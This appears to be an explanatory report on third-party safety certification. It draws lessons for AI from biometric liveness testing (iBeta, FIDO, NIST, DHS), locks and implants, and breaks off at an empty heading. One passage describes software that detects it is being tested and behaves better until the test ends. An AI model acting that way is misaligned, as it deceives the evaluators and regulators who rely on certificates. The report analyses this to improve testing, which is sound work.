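# Third-party AI safety attestations: lessons from liveness, antivirus and crash-test certification

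## What a safety certificate is, and three ways it can mislead

A safety certificate is a signed statement by an outside body that a product or its maker meets stated criteria. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* traces the practice to about 1800, when high-pressure steam boilers began to explode in growing numbers and insurers devised ways to certify them. In 1894 William Merrill founded Underwriters' Laboratories, which examined fire doors and fire extinguishers for the insurance industry. Similar schemes now cover cars, locks, medical implants, antivirus programs and, very recently, AI systems.

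Economists explain the demand for certificates by the fact that sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. In George Akerlof's example, which Anderson and Fuloria retell, a town has 100 used cars for sale, half worth $2,000 and half worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell the cars apart might offer $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so almost all the cars left on the market are bad and the price falls towards $1,000. A certificate that buyers trust would let the good cars sell for what they are worth, but only if it costs less for the seller of a good car to get than for the seller of a bad one.

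People who rely on a safety certificate seldom see the examination behind it. A hospital choosing an AI system, a regulator deciding whether to allow it on the market and a court hearing a claim after it has caused harm may all be looking at the same certificate, with a mark, a date and the number of a standard. It may have been issued because skilled people attacked the system and failed to break it, because the system passed a list of tests that the developer had read beforehand, or merely because the developer keeps its records in order.

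The California State Senate has announced a law, SB 813, that takes effect in January 2027 and sets up a voluntary framework for private bodies to assess AI systems. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators of the most capable systems had no more access than an ordinary user and made one-off assessments of products that developers keep changing.

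### Who does what

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by two international standards organisations. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the process. A standards body writes the requirements and, often, the method for checking them. The maker submits a product, and a laboratory tests it and reports the data. The laboratory does not decide whether the product conforms. A certifier reviews the evidence, makes that decision, and issues the certificate. An accreditation body examines the laboratories and the certifiers. The buyer, court or regulator who relies on the result has usually taken no part in the process.

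An *attestation* is a signed statement by an examiner that a product or organisation meets stated criteria. It is called a *declaration* if the maker signs it and a *certification* if an outside body does. A certification usually allows the holder to display a mark. *Accreditation* is official recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent, and it does not cover any individual product. A maker who advertises that an accredited laboratory tested its product is therefore telling the buyer about the laboratory's competence. Accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance, as Carnahan and Phelps note, so the chain of checking ends in a self-declaration.

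ISO/IEC requires a third party to be independent of the provider, and defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. That definition does not exclude payment, so a laboratory that depends on the maker's fees for its income can still count as a third party. An attestation also does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

The word "certified" also covers quite different kinds of work. Testing a product means measuring one or more of its characteristics by a set procedure. Auditing an organisation means gathering records and other information to judge how far its processes meet requirements. Verifying a claim means confirming that a statement about the past is true. An examiner could verify that a developer ran a certain test in March and got the result it published, without assessing whether the test was any good.

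The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse in 1997, renewed the approval three times and also examined the design file. From October 2002 the manufacturer was filling implants with a gel that did not appear in that file, and French inspectors discovered this only in March 2010. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to act once evidence suggested that a device might not comply.

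France's Cour de cassation found such evidence in the company's purchase accounts in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). The company had bought none of the approved gel in 2004, though it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and the court held that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. It still quashed part of the lower court's judgment, because that court had dated the effects of TÜV's failings from 2001, before the fraud began. A patient would have been wrong to think the mark meant that somebody had opened an implant and looked at the gel, and no rule had required anybody to do so.

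### The design features

Many certification schemes share three features: a fixed suite, a vendor-selected lab and pass/fail reporting. Each can mislead even when everyone involved is honest.

A *fixed suite* is a set of tests that the examiner chooses before seeing the product and does not change in response to how the product behaves. An *adaptive attacker* studies a defence and changes method until something works. Suppose a laboratory tests a banknote reader with 200 notes of each of five kinds of forgery, and the machine accepts 10 of the 1,000, an error rate of 1 per cent. A sixth kind, which the laboratory never tried, gets through 80 times in 100. A forger who picked one of the six kinds at random would succeed about 14 times in 100, but an adaptive attacker does not pick at random. If *p(a)* is the chance that attack *a* succeeds, the suite estimates the average of *p* over the attacks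 in it, which is 0.01. The adaptive attacker gets the largest *p* among all the attacks he can find, which is 0.80. If his tries are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or just over 99 per cent. Testing 100,000 notes of the same five kinds instead of 1,000 would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise but would provide no information about the sixth kind.

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives a statistical reason to expect a sixth forgery to exist. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who spends 10 million hours finds about 10,000, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about 1 per cent. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which does not follow from his inputs; the corrected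 figures are worse for the defender.) He notes that some conditions help the defender. If only one bug in a hundred matters to security, the attacker needs a hundred times the effort, though still far less than the defender. One repair may remove a whole class of bugs, or the critical part of a system may be small enough to search completely. In those last two cases, which are not typical of large products, a test suite can come close to covering the danger.

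American standards for high-security locks required a lock to resist picking for a given time but did not mention bumping, in which an intruder inserts a cut-down key and taps it with a soft hammer so that the pins jump and the cylinder turns. Anderson and Fuloria report that most high-security locks on the market proved easy to open covertly by bumping and similar techniques. In their view, the vendors had in effect written the standards and had chosen threats they could deal with fairly easily. Some standards state their limits explicitly. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), which governs tests of whether a sensor can spot a mask or photograph, excludes "overall system-level security or vulnerability assessment" from its scope.

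A *vendor-selected lab* is a laboratory that the maker chooses and pays. This can bias results even without bribery. If laboratories differ in strictness, makers will drift to the lenient ones, and the strict ones must relax or lose business. Anderson and Fuloria compare this to British school-leaving exams, where competing companies sell the papers and schools pick the ones they think are easiest. A maker that fails at one laboratory can also try another. If a product has a one-in-five chance of passing at any given laboratory and the results are independent, it has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least one of five. The public may hear only of the pass.

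Lax examination also affects who applies. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman compared websites that carried a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe with the rest of a list of more than 500,000 leading sites. He found that 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the others. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, he argued that a seal given without much checking attracts the sites that most need one. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12 per cent of applicants never earned the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. But even a fairly demanding process can leave a worse-than-average group holding the seal. Edelman's measure is also open to challenge, because it relied on ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service on whose advisory board he sat.

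*Pass/fail reporting* leaves out the score. A product that lets through one attack in twenty has about an 8 per cent chance of stopping all of 50 attempts and almost no chance of stopping all of 5,000, but the certificate looks the same after either test. It also tends to leave out what the examiner tested. IBM's 4758, a device for guarding cryptographic keys, was the first product to win the top grade under an American government scheme. Anderson and Fuloria recount an attack that extracted keys through the software running on the device. The certificate covered only the hardware, and most of IBM's customers had not known that.

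### Who adapts, and when

An outside attacker adapts after the examination. Even if the laboratory was strict, the maker honest and the certificate accurate when it was issued, the attacker may defeat the product with a method that nobody had tried on it. The locks failed in this way. Examiners provide some protection if they keep attacking certified products and can suspend or withdraw a certificate when an attack succeeds.

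A maker adapts before the examination by designing its product for the test. Appliance makers, for example, design closely to the requirement for ENERGY STAR, the American label for efficient appliances. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2013) found that almost all the refrigerators and air conditioners for sale at three large retailers in late 2012 were at either the legal minimum efficiency or the ENERGY STAR requirement. After the government tightened the requirement for refrigerators in 2004 and 2008, makers released models that met the new requirement within a year.

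Designing a refrigerator to meet an efficiency label is not cheating, and such a refrigerator still uses less electricity than one at the legal minimum. But *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (Houde, 2018) warns that a simple label may crowd out higher quality than the label requires. The harm is greater when the test covers only some of the dangers. A lock-maker can meet a standard that tests only picking without protecting customers from burglars who use bump keys. The natural remedy is to keep some test items secret from makers, so they cannot tune their products to them.

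A product that runs software can detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends. A fixed test suite makes detection easier because the conditions are the same every time. Keeping the individual test items secret helps little if they still look like test items. The examiner has to make the test resemble ordinary use, measure the product during ordinary use, or inspect how it works inside.

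### The case for fixed suites

Much of the attachment to fixed test suites comes from their use on products such as boilers and fire doors. Fire does not adapt to the inspector's procedure, so a well-chosen list of tests can stay valid for decades. Fixed tests also have advantages where attackers do adapt. A second laboratory can repeat a written test and catch the first one's mistakes, which it cannot easily do with an expert's improvised attacks. Officials also have a standard to check results against. Houde recounts that in 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that 21 certified refrigerator models had gone through faulty testing and announced that they would lose the label. Finally, makers know in advance what they must achieve, as fairness requires if a failure will keep them off the market.

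The time an evaluation takes also matters a great deal. Under the US government's early scheme for certifying secure computers, engineers from a division of the National Security Agency examined each system closely. Anderson and Fuloria report that this often took two to three years, and that certified products were always well behind those on general sale. Few buyers would accept that delay for a product that changes monthly.

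Passing a test suite also establishes a minimum level of protection. Most of the suite's attack methods were included because they are known and cheap, and if a product blocks them, an attacker has to find a new one. If each new idea has a 5 per cent chance of working, the attacker needs to try about 14 for an even chance of success. Many attackers will not make that effort, though a well-funded one will.

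Comparability is perhaps the strongest point in favour of certification, and the lock industry has made the case for it. ASTM International, a standards organisation, added a test of resistance to bumping to its padlock specification after internet videos showed the public how to make and use a bump key. Billy Edwards of the Master Lock Company, who sat on the committee, said that many firms had claimed bump resistance but there had been no way to quantify it. The new test gave makers, locksmiths and customers a common scale. Its first version still depended on the tester's judgement, and engineers were working on a machine to bump locks the same way every time.

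## Liveness testing under ISO/IEC 30107-3

Someone who opens a bank account by phone usually photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. A printed photograph of the right person would match too, so the bank also needs software to judge whether a living person is in front of the camera. This is called *liveness detection*, or *presentation attack detection* in the standards. A *presentation attack* means showing a biometric sensor something false, such as a photograph or a mask, to defeat it. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for logging in without passwords, told the trade publication Biometric Update that weak checks on new customers create "a big back door for attackers" (*FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*). If an impostor opens an account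 in someone else's name, strong checks at later logins protect the impostor's access to it.

A liveness detector can make two kinds of error. It can accept a mask, which may lead to a security breach, or reject a real customer, which causes inconvenience, as the Colorado testing laboratory iBeta explains in *Biometric Spoofing/PAD Testing*. Vendors can trade one error for the other by making the software more or less strict. A detector that rejected everybody would stop every mask, so one error rate means little without the other.

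### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing liveness detectors. It sets out how to measure the two errors and what a tester must report. It has no pass mark and no levels.

Testers work with *attack species*, a term for one kind of false object made in one way. Paper masks made by a single method are one species, whichever faces appear on them. For each species the tester calculates the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER:

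APCER = attacks accepted as genuine ÷ attacks made with that species

The rate for real users is the bona fide presentation classification error rate, or BPCER:

BPCER = genuine presentations rejected ÷ genuine presentations made

The standard, whose English text appears in the Czech edition, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), forbids testers to combine these two rates into one figure. It also recommends judging a detector's performance against attackers of a given ability by the APCER of the most successful species they could use. The same reasoning applied in the banknote example, where the forger used whichever forgery worked best.

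The standard's introduction illustrates the point with two systems, each tested 100 times against each of ten species (ISO, 2023). One system detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, or 90 per cent overall. The other detects 85 per cent of attacks from every species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species will beat it every time. The first system is the better choice only if something else keeps attackers from using that species.

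The tester's report must give the number of species, objects, materials and people involved, and the results for each species. It must also describe how the tester made the objects, how much skill and effort that took, and how much the tester knew about the detector's workings. But the standard allows a shorter report for general circulation that leaves out or generalises sensitive details. This is reasonable, because a published recipe for a successful mask would help criminals, but a buyer who sees only the short version may not learn what the laboratory tried.

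ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers performance testing but not vulnerability assessment, so a laboratory can follow it fully without trying to find a way past the product. The standard explains the difference using the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Under that framework, an evaluator first measures how well the detector handles a standard set of objects, then tries to get round it. A product with good detection rates still fails if the evaluator can build, within the effort allowed for the evaluation, a single "golden fake" that works repeatedly. ISO (2020) published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3, for this kind of evaluation.

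The scope also covers only attacks made at the capture device, which for a selfie check is the camera. It excludes injection attacks, which feed false images into the data stream. iBeta launched a separate test for these in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

Within that scope, laboratories have some freedom to adapt their tests. ISO/IEC 30107-3 suggests that testers run a first round, then test at length any object that fooled the detector and try to improve promising objects that fell short. It therefore does not require a fixed test suite, though a laboratory may choose to use one.

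### Where the levels come from

Vendors usually advertise a test level rather than an APCER for a named species, and the best-known levels are iBeta's. *PAD Testing* (2022), iBeta's sheet for prospective clients, begins by stating that ISO 30107 "establishes two main levels" of testing. Yet it also explains that ISO standards contain no metrics or limits that would indicate certification. It adds that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which oversees the laboratory's accreditation, does not let iBeta or its clients claim that a product is certified to an ISO standard.

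In *Yoti passes iBeta Level 2 presentation attack detection test*, the trade publication Biometric Update also described Level 2 as the highest level in the standard. iBeta introduced a Level 3 in June 2025, although the current edition of the standard dates from January 2023.

Other laboratories use the same label. The German company BioID (2025) announced in August that it was the first in the world to pass Level 3. Five months later, the British company Yoti became the first to pass iBeta's Level 3, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*. Paravision reached Level 3 at the laboratory Ingenium, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision biometric liveness detection reaches PAD Level 3 in Ingenium evaluation*. These claims are compatible because each laboratory runs its own test, but a buyer cannot assume that the tests are equally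 hard. ISO warns that laboratories may not reproduce each other's error rates even when their tests are similar.

### An iBeta test, step by step

The vendor hires iBeta and fills in a checklist about its product. In a readiness review, iBeta decides which attack species are relevant, and the vendor cannot choose them. iBeta then collects high-quality images of volunteers, makes the false objects and presents them to the product.

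The limits depend on the level. Most of the figures below for Levels 1 and 2 come from iBeta's 2022 sheet, and those for Level 3 come from its 2026 letters. The eight-hour limit comes from *iBeta Certification Trends 2025*, an industry blog post and a weaker source.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | Layman | More knowledge, specialised materials | Well funded, with background knowledge of the system |
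| Typical objects | Photographs, paper masks, videos on a screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks | Custom-made, hyper-realistic masks |
| Species | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Material cost per species | Up to $30 | Up to $300 | Limit eased |
| Test time per species | 8 hours | 24 hours | 56 hours |
| Attacks per species | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Successful attacks allowed | 0% | 1% | 0% in the published passes |

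iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025) describes one such test, of a face scanner made by Iris ID. The testers alternated one genuine presentation with three attacks until they had made 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations for each species, or until 24 hours had passed. The scanner displayed "Live", "Fake" or "Undecided" each time, and only "Live" counted as a successful attack. None of the 750 attacks, which covered five species, succeeded.

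Level 2 allows a penetration rate of 1 per cent. If iBeta applies that limit to each species, one successful attack in 150 is acceptable and two are not. If it applies the limit to the total, seven in 750 are acceptable, and all seven could come from the same species. That species would have an APCER of nearly 5 per cent, which is why the standard calls for a separate APCER for each species.

Level 3, so far available only for faces, gives testers more freedom. David Yambay, iBeta's deputy director of biometrics, said in *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored post on Biometric Update, that the tester would have time to think about every attempt. The laboratory adjusts the lighting and surroundings to suit the system under attack. A tester who used all 56 hours for 200 presentations would have nearly 17 minutes for each, compared with about seven at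 Level 2. This is closer to what an adaptive attacker does, but Level 3 covers only three species, fewer than Level 2.

The procedure is also more demanding than a real attack in one respect. The volunteers cooperate, so the laboratory makes its masks from excellent images, while a thief may have only a few pictures from social media.

After testing, iBeta writes a confirmation letter of about a page. It lists the product, version, test device, dates, level, number of attacks and APCER. It does not name the species or give the number of masks or volunteers. Readers have to look in the final report for the BPCER.

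Leaving out the BPCER matters because a vendor could reach zero per cent APCER with software that rejects many real customers. iBeta limits the BPCER, and its website lists the limit that applied to each test. *iBeta Certification Trends 2025* gives the limits as 15 per cent for Levels 1 and 2 and 10 per cent for Level 3. If those figures are right, a product could pass Level 2 while rejecting about one real customer in seven.

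The sample of genuine presentations is also small. The standard recommends using more than the "rule of 30" requires, a biometrics convention that a test should be large enough to produce at least 30 errors. Yoti's Level 3 test included 150 genuine presentations, which would produce 30 errors only if the software rejected one in five of them.

### What zero successes in 150 means

Suppose that a species really does get past a detector with probability *p* on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in 150 attempts is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of such a clean result comes from solving

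(1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* = 0.0198, or about 2 per cent. This is the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after *n* attempts with no successes, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

An attacker who can try *k* times has a probability of at least one success of

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 2 per cent and 20 tries, an attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. With 50 tries it is about 64 per cent. The detector's true error rate for the species may be far lower, or even zero, but 150 attempts cannot distinguish a detector that never fails from one that an attacker with 20 tries would beat a third of the time. The service that uses the detector can reduce the risk by limiting the number of tries, but the liveness test does not examine that limit.

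Pooling the results for all five species makes them look stronger. Zero successes in 750 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.4 per cent, but only for the average success rate across the five. The laboratory made 150 attempts with each species.

Even the 2 per cent figure is too optimistic, because the attempts are not independent. iBeta's 2022 sheet specifies ten volunteers for a liveness test. If the laboratory makes one mask of each volunteer for a given species, it presents every mask 15 times. If the system detects a mask on the first attempt because of a flaw in the mask, it will probably detect it on the next 14 too, so those attempts add little information.

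In the extreme case, each mask either always works or never works, so the 150 attacks amount to only ten independent observations, one per mask. Zero successes in ten gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the share of masks that work, with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If the true share were 26 per cent, an attacker who made three masks of that species would have about a 59 per cent chance that at least one worked. Most products presumably fall between the two extremes.

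Dependence between tries also changes the attacker's chance of success. If 2 per cent of masks always work and the rest never do, 20 tries with the same mask have a 2 per cent chance of success, rather than the 33 per cent that independent tries would give. The attacker would need 20 masks to reach 33 per cent. A limit on tries would then do little, and the cost of a mask would matter more.

ISO acknowledges that the uncertainty for each species depends on the number of objects and individuals tested, but iBeta's letters omit those figures. The vendor FaceTec published a table of test results that lists a zero per cent success rate for 1,800 attacks at iBeta's Level 2 in 2019, with "6 high-fidelity artifacts". If that means six species, the laboratory may have used many masks. If it means six objects, each was presented to the camera an average of 300 times, and the 1,800 attacks are much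 weaker evidence than they appear.

These bounds apply only to the species in the test. According to the standard, the reported performance "does not provide any information regarding its effectiveness" against untested attacks. For fingerprints, ISO notes that known materials alone could define tens of thousands of species. A proper statistical study would require hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates would still not carry over to new materials.

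### Who controls the result

The vendor commissions the test, pays for it and decides whether to disclose it. In *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers*, Biometric Update reported that iBeta left some clients' letters off its website because they had chosen not to disclose that they had taken part. The public list also omits failed tests, because only products that pass receive a letter. When Yoti passed Level 3, an iBeta director said that several other companies were trying to pass, but did not name them.

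iBeta allows a vendor that fails two retries in the readiness review and one in the testing phase, where the vendor must also sign a change order for the hours already spent. If attempts are independent, a detector that lets through one attack in a thousand has about a 41 per cent chance of stopping all 900 attacks at Level 1. One retry raises its chance of passing to about 65 per cent, even if the vendor changes nothing.

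Most vendors would presumably fix the weakness before trying again, which benefits their customers. Ryan Borgstrom, iBeta's director of biometrics, urges vendors to keep testing and retraining their software. But a fix aimed at the mask that got through may not stop other masks, and a vendor that passes on its second attempt gets the same letter as one that passes on its first.

iBeta's letters carry no expiry date, but each applies only to the version tested. This can leave gaps even for a vendor that has passed twice. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) covers version 2.4.2 of the company's algorithm, while the Level 2 letter five months later covers version 2.5.3 and states that the testers used only mid-level methods. Neither letter covers simple attacks, such as printed photographs, against the newer version. A better mask detector will probably stop a photograph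 too, but software updates sometimes break things that used to work.

Yoti has dealt with this problem voluntarily. After passing Levels 1 and 2, it asked for a further test of a newer version, which iBeta's *Yoti Levels 1 and 2 Partial Test Confirmation Letter* (2025) describes as a retest "to confirm continued conformance". By the time of iBeta's *Yoti PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026), the company had another version. If the version names are dates, the two versions are only ten weeks apart. Retesting every release at that pace would be expensive, and iBeta estimates that a Level 2 project takes six to eight weeks.

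### The letter and the advertisement

Incode, an identity verification company, passed Level 3 in February 2026. According to iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026), testers used three species (types) of attack instrument against version 1.0 of two applications, one on a Samsung Galaxy S23 and one on an iPhone 16. They made 450 attacks on each phone, and iBeta "was not able to gain a liveness classification", the only measure of success the letter reports.

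Incode accurately announced the result as "900 attacks. Zero got through." It also wrote that the test "simulates the most sophisticated presentation attacks available today", which goes well beyond iBeta's letter. iBeta confirmed that it used high-level methods within 56 hours per species, under the terms of a contract. It did not claim to have tried the best attacks in existence, and three species could hardly include them all.

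Other vendors use the word "certified", which iBeta tells them to avoid. *Identy.io Achieves ISO/IEC 30107-3 Level 2 PAD Compliance with Perfect Score* (2025) describes the company as "compliance certified". iBeta has not been careful either. Its letters place the name of the ISO standard next to the phrase "in compliance with Level 3", which wrongly suggests that the standard defines the level, and in its notice about the new test iBeta promised "robust certification".

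Some people in the industry have objected to this use of results. BixeLab, an Australian competitor of iBeta, warned that people often compare or summarise Level 3 results outside the conditions of the test (Biometric Update, *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*). The vendor Shufti has passed Level 3 on iOS and Android but has cautioned against relying too much on laboratory figures for deepfake detection (Biometric Update, *Shufti biometric PAD clears iBeta Level 3 with 0 errors*).

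A public letter can contain more. After testing a product from the company Mobai, the Swiss research institute Idiap published a four-page *Attestation Letter* (2025) that includes a table of the measured error rates. A laboratory can publish such error rates without revealing how it made a mask.

### How FIDO certification differs

The FIDO Alliance runs a certification scheme for face verification that corrects several of these weaknesses. It tests the whole system, including whether the software matches the face to the right person. The *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) specify 14 attack species, at least four of which must suit the technology of the product under test. The laboratory makes one object per species for each of 15 volunteers and presents each object ten times, for a total of 150 attacks per species and 2,100 in all.

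FIDO's pass mark is more lenient than iBeta's. Attacks may succeed up to 7 per cent of the time for any one species, or 10 times in 150, and the overall rate across all species must stay below 4 per cent. A separate FIDO scheme, for fingerprint readers and other biometric components of login devices, allows up to 15 per cent per species at its lower grade. FIDO counts an attack as successful only if the system both classifies the false face as live and accepts it as the right person, whereas a liveness-only test requires only the first.

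iBeta's test is therefore stricter but narrower. A detector that let through one attack in 200, whatever the species, would almost certainly pass FIDO's test. Its chance of stopping all 900 attacks in iBeta's Level 1 test would be only about 1 per cent. A detector that was helpless against one species could pass at iBeta if the laboratory did not select that species, while FIDO's longer list would be more likely to include it. In its 2022 sheet, written before Level 3 existed, iBeta itself called the FIDO route "more rigorous".

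FIDO also prevents vendors from doing well against attacks such as masks simply by making the software reject too many genuine users. The vendor must fix the software's sensitivity before the test, and the software may reject no more than 5 or 7 per cent of genuine users.

Certified face verification systems must allow no more than five verification transactions. Even with that limit, a type of attack that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has about a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. FIDO tests with the limit switched off, so the laboratory measures only the detector, and the vendor's own controls must limit repeated attempts.

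The vendor still chooses and contracts with the laboratory, but under the FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024), the Alliance's secretariat approves the test plan, reviews the report and decides whether to issue the certificate. Face verification certificates expire after three years, with a six-month grace period for retesting. If the vendor makes a significant software update or someone finds a vulnerability, the vendor must submit an analysis and the secretariat decides whether the product needs another test. The secretariat can also suspend or revoke a certificate.

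Much of this happens out of public view. Only the vendor may share the laboratory's report, and some certifications are confidential. During a suspension, FIDO removes the product from its public list but does not announce why. A customer who checked the list before the suspension might never learn of it.

FIDO also requires the laboratory to give the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials for the selected species "well in advance of testing". This is fair to the vendor and makes results easier to reproduce, but it lets the vendor train its software on the kinds of object the laboratory will use.

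## Government liveness tests with withheld attacks, and attacks the standard excludes

NIST, the US standards institute that oversees iBeta's accreditation, also tests liveness software itself. Developers entered its 2023 test for free and did not know which attacks it would include. NIST published every entrant's scores by name. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports the results for 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers.

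Developers submitted their software in January and February 2023, and NIST ran it on its own computers. The test used about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine people, from an archive that developers could not see. The attacks fell into nine types, all of which had appeared in public documents. A developer could therefore have prepared for each of them, but NIST kept its selection secret to discourage tuning. This mild form of withheld test can show whether software detects attacks that its developer had no special reason to expect, but not whether it would detect a new kind of attack. After the test, NIST described only the types that several developers' software could already detect, and identified the rest by number.

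NIST used five of the attack types to test impersonation, in which an attacker tries to pass as someone else. To compare the algorithms fairly, NIST adjusted each one to reject 1 per cent of genuine images (a BPCER of 1 per cent) and then counted the attacks that algorithm missed.

| Impersonation attack | Miss rate of best algorithm | Miss rate of tenth-best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.8% |
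| The same, with the edges cropped out | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 59% |

The other 72 algorithms did no better than the figures in the right-hand column, so most of the algorithms missed at least 59 per cent of type 4 attacks.

A good result on one type of attack did not reliably predict good results on the others. An algorithm from ID R&D missed none of the ordinary photographs, but it missed 10 per cent of type 1 attacks and 42 per cent of types 4 and 7. Cyberlink's algorithm did best on type 4 but was not among the top ten for photographs. When NIST added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation, presumably because the four missed different attacks.

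The cropped photographs show how a detector can pass a test for the wrong reason. The original images usually showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. When NIST cropped these out of the same 1,417 images, error rates rose for every algorithm. One algorithm, from Alice Biometrics, had caught every original, so a fixed suite of only those images would have given it a perfect score. After the cropping it fell out of the top ten, so it missed at least about 6 per cent. Some of the software had probably learned to look for borders and fingers, which an attacker can keep out of the picture.

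Miss rates also depend on how strictly the software is set. ID R&D's algorithm missed 10 per cent of type 1 attacks when it rejected 1 per cent of genuine images. To miss only 1 per cent of the attacks, it had to reject 8.2 per cent of genuine images. Products at Level 2 may reject up to 15 per cent of genuine users and accept up to 1 per cent of attacks, according to iBeta's public list, *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*. On type 1 attacks, ID R&D's algorithm would meet both limits at the stricter setting but exceed the attack limit at the looser one. No algorithm could reduce its miss rate on type 4 attacks to 1 per cent without rejecting at least 20 per cent of genuine images.

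NIST tested only software that judges an existing picture. A phone that flashes coloured light at the user, uses a depth sensor or prompts the user to turn their head might do better. Testing on archived images also leaves out how and where people use their phones, such as in a dark room.

### The Homeland Security demonstrations

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two larger exercises with volunteers at its Maryland Test Facility. The Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) covered liveness in 2024, and the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) ran in 2025 and produced liveness results in March 2026. Both tested *passive* systems, which judge images someone has already taken, and *active* systems, which take part in the capture and may ask the user to blink or move.

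The testers divided attacks into three classes. According to the vendor Facephi, class A covers printed photographs and images on a screen, class B covers paper masks and video playback, and class C covers sophisticated attacks that need special hardware and a lot of money.

For RIVTD, DHS chose six of the eight active systems that applied and 15 of the 17 passive ones. It set a limit of 3 per cent on both APCER, the share of attacks accepted, and BPCER, the share of genuine users rejected. It recorded each system's worst APCER across phones and attack species. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, no active system met the BPCER limit, with rates ranging from 3.5 to 58.6 per cent. The active systems did better against attacks. DHS tested each on an iPhone and an Android phone, and of the 12 combinations, ten met the APCER limit for class A and six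 met it for classes B and C. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the BPCER limit. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack.

The worst system let through 88 per cent of the printed and on-screen photographs, while the median was 2 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. These are the cheapest attacks, and DHS considered the systems broadly representative of the state of the art.

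The perfect scores also call for some caution. The testers made a little over 1,200 attacks. Even if all of them had targeted the six active systems, each system would have faced only about 200, or roughly 67 in each class. By the rule of three, zero errors in 67 independent attempts is compatible with a true error rate of about 4.5 per cent, which is above the limit.

Besides detecting liveness, a bank also has to check the identity document and match the selfie to the photograph on it, and a genuine customer must pass all three stages. If each stage accepts 90 per cent of genuine customers and their errors are independent, 73 per cent get through. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) cites a DHS analysis of 3,024 combinations of these components. The median combination accepted 46 per cent of genuine users, and fewer than 1 per cent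 met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC, the contractor whose laboratory carries out this testing, promotes testing as a service in the article, but the figures come from DHS's published analysis.

RIVTD tested passive systems on well-lit pictures that volunteers took with help from staff. Researchers from SAIC and DHS then tested worse conditions. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) had 634 volunteers take selfies on three phone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1 per cent of genuine users. In office lighting with help from staff, seven of the nine systems kept rejections below 3 per cent on all three phones. Four did when volunteers used an automatic capture app by themselves, and only one did in low light.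 Another system rejected nobody in office lighting but 66 per cent of iPhone users in low light.

The experiment did not include attacks, but it has implications for security. Almost everyone who uses a bank's app is genuine, and these users complain when it rejects them. Howard and colleagues warn that an operator may respond by loosening the settings, which lets more attacks through even in good light. A certificate earned at the original settings would then overstate customers' protection.

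### What RIVR found

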